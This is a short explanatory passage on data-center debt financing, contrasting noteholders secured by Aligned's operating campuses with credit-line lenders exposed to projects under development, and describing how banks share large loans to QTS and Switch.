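A lender's risk depends heavily on which buildings secure its loan. The noteholders have a claim on four campuses with paying tenants, while the credit line depends on projects that were still in development when Aligned arranged it. If one of those projects failed, the credit line's lenders could lose money while the noteholders were still paid in full. The owners might hand the failed site to the lenders and keep the rest of Aligned, unless they had guaranteed the debt.

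Banks reduce their risk by sharing large loans. Eleven lenders took part in a $6.92 billion loan to QTS in December 2025, an average of about $630 million each, and more than 25 banks joined two financings for Switch, according to S&P Global (2026). Sharing protects a bank well against one bad project but much less against an industry-wide slump, because the bank may hold a piece of many such loans.
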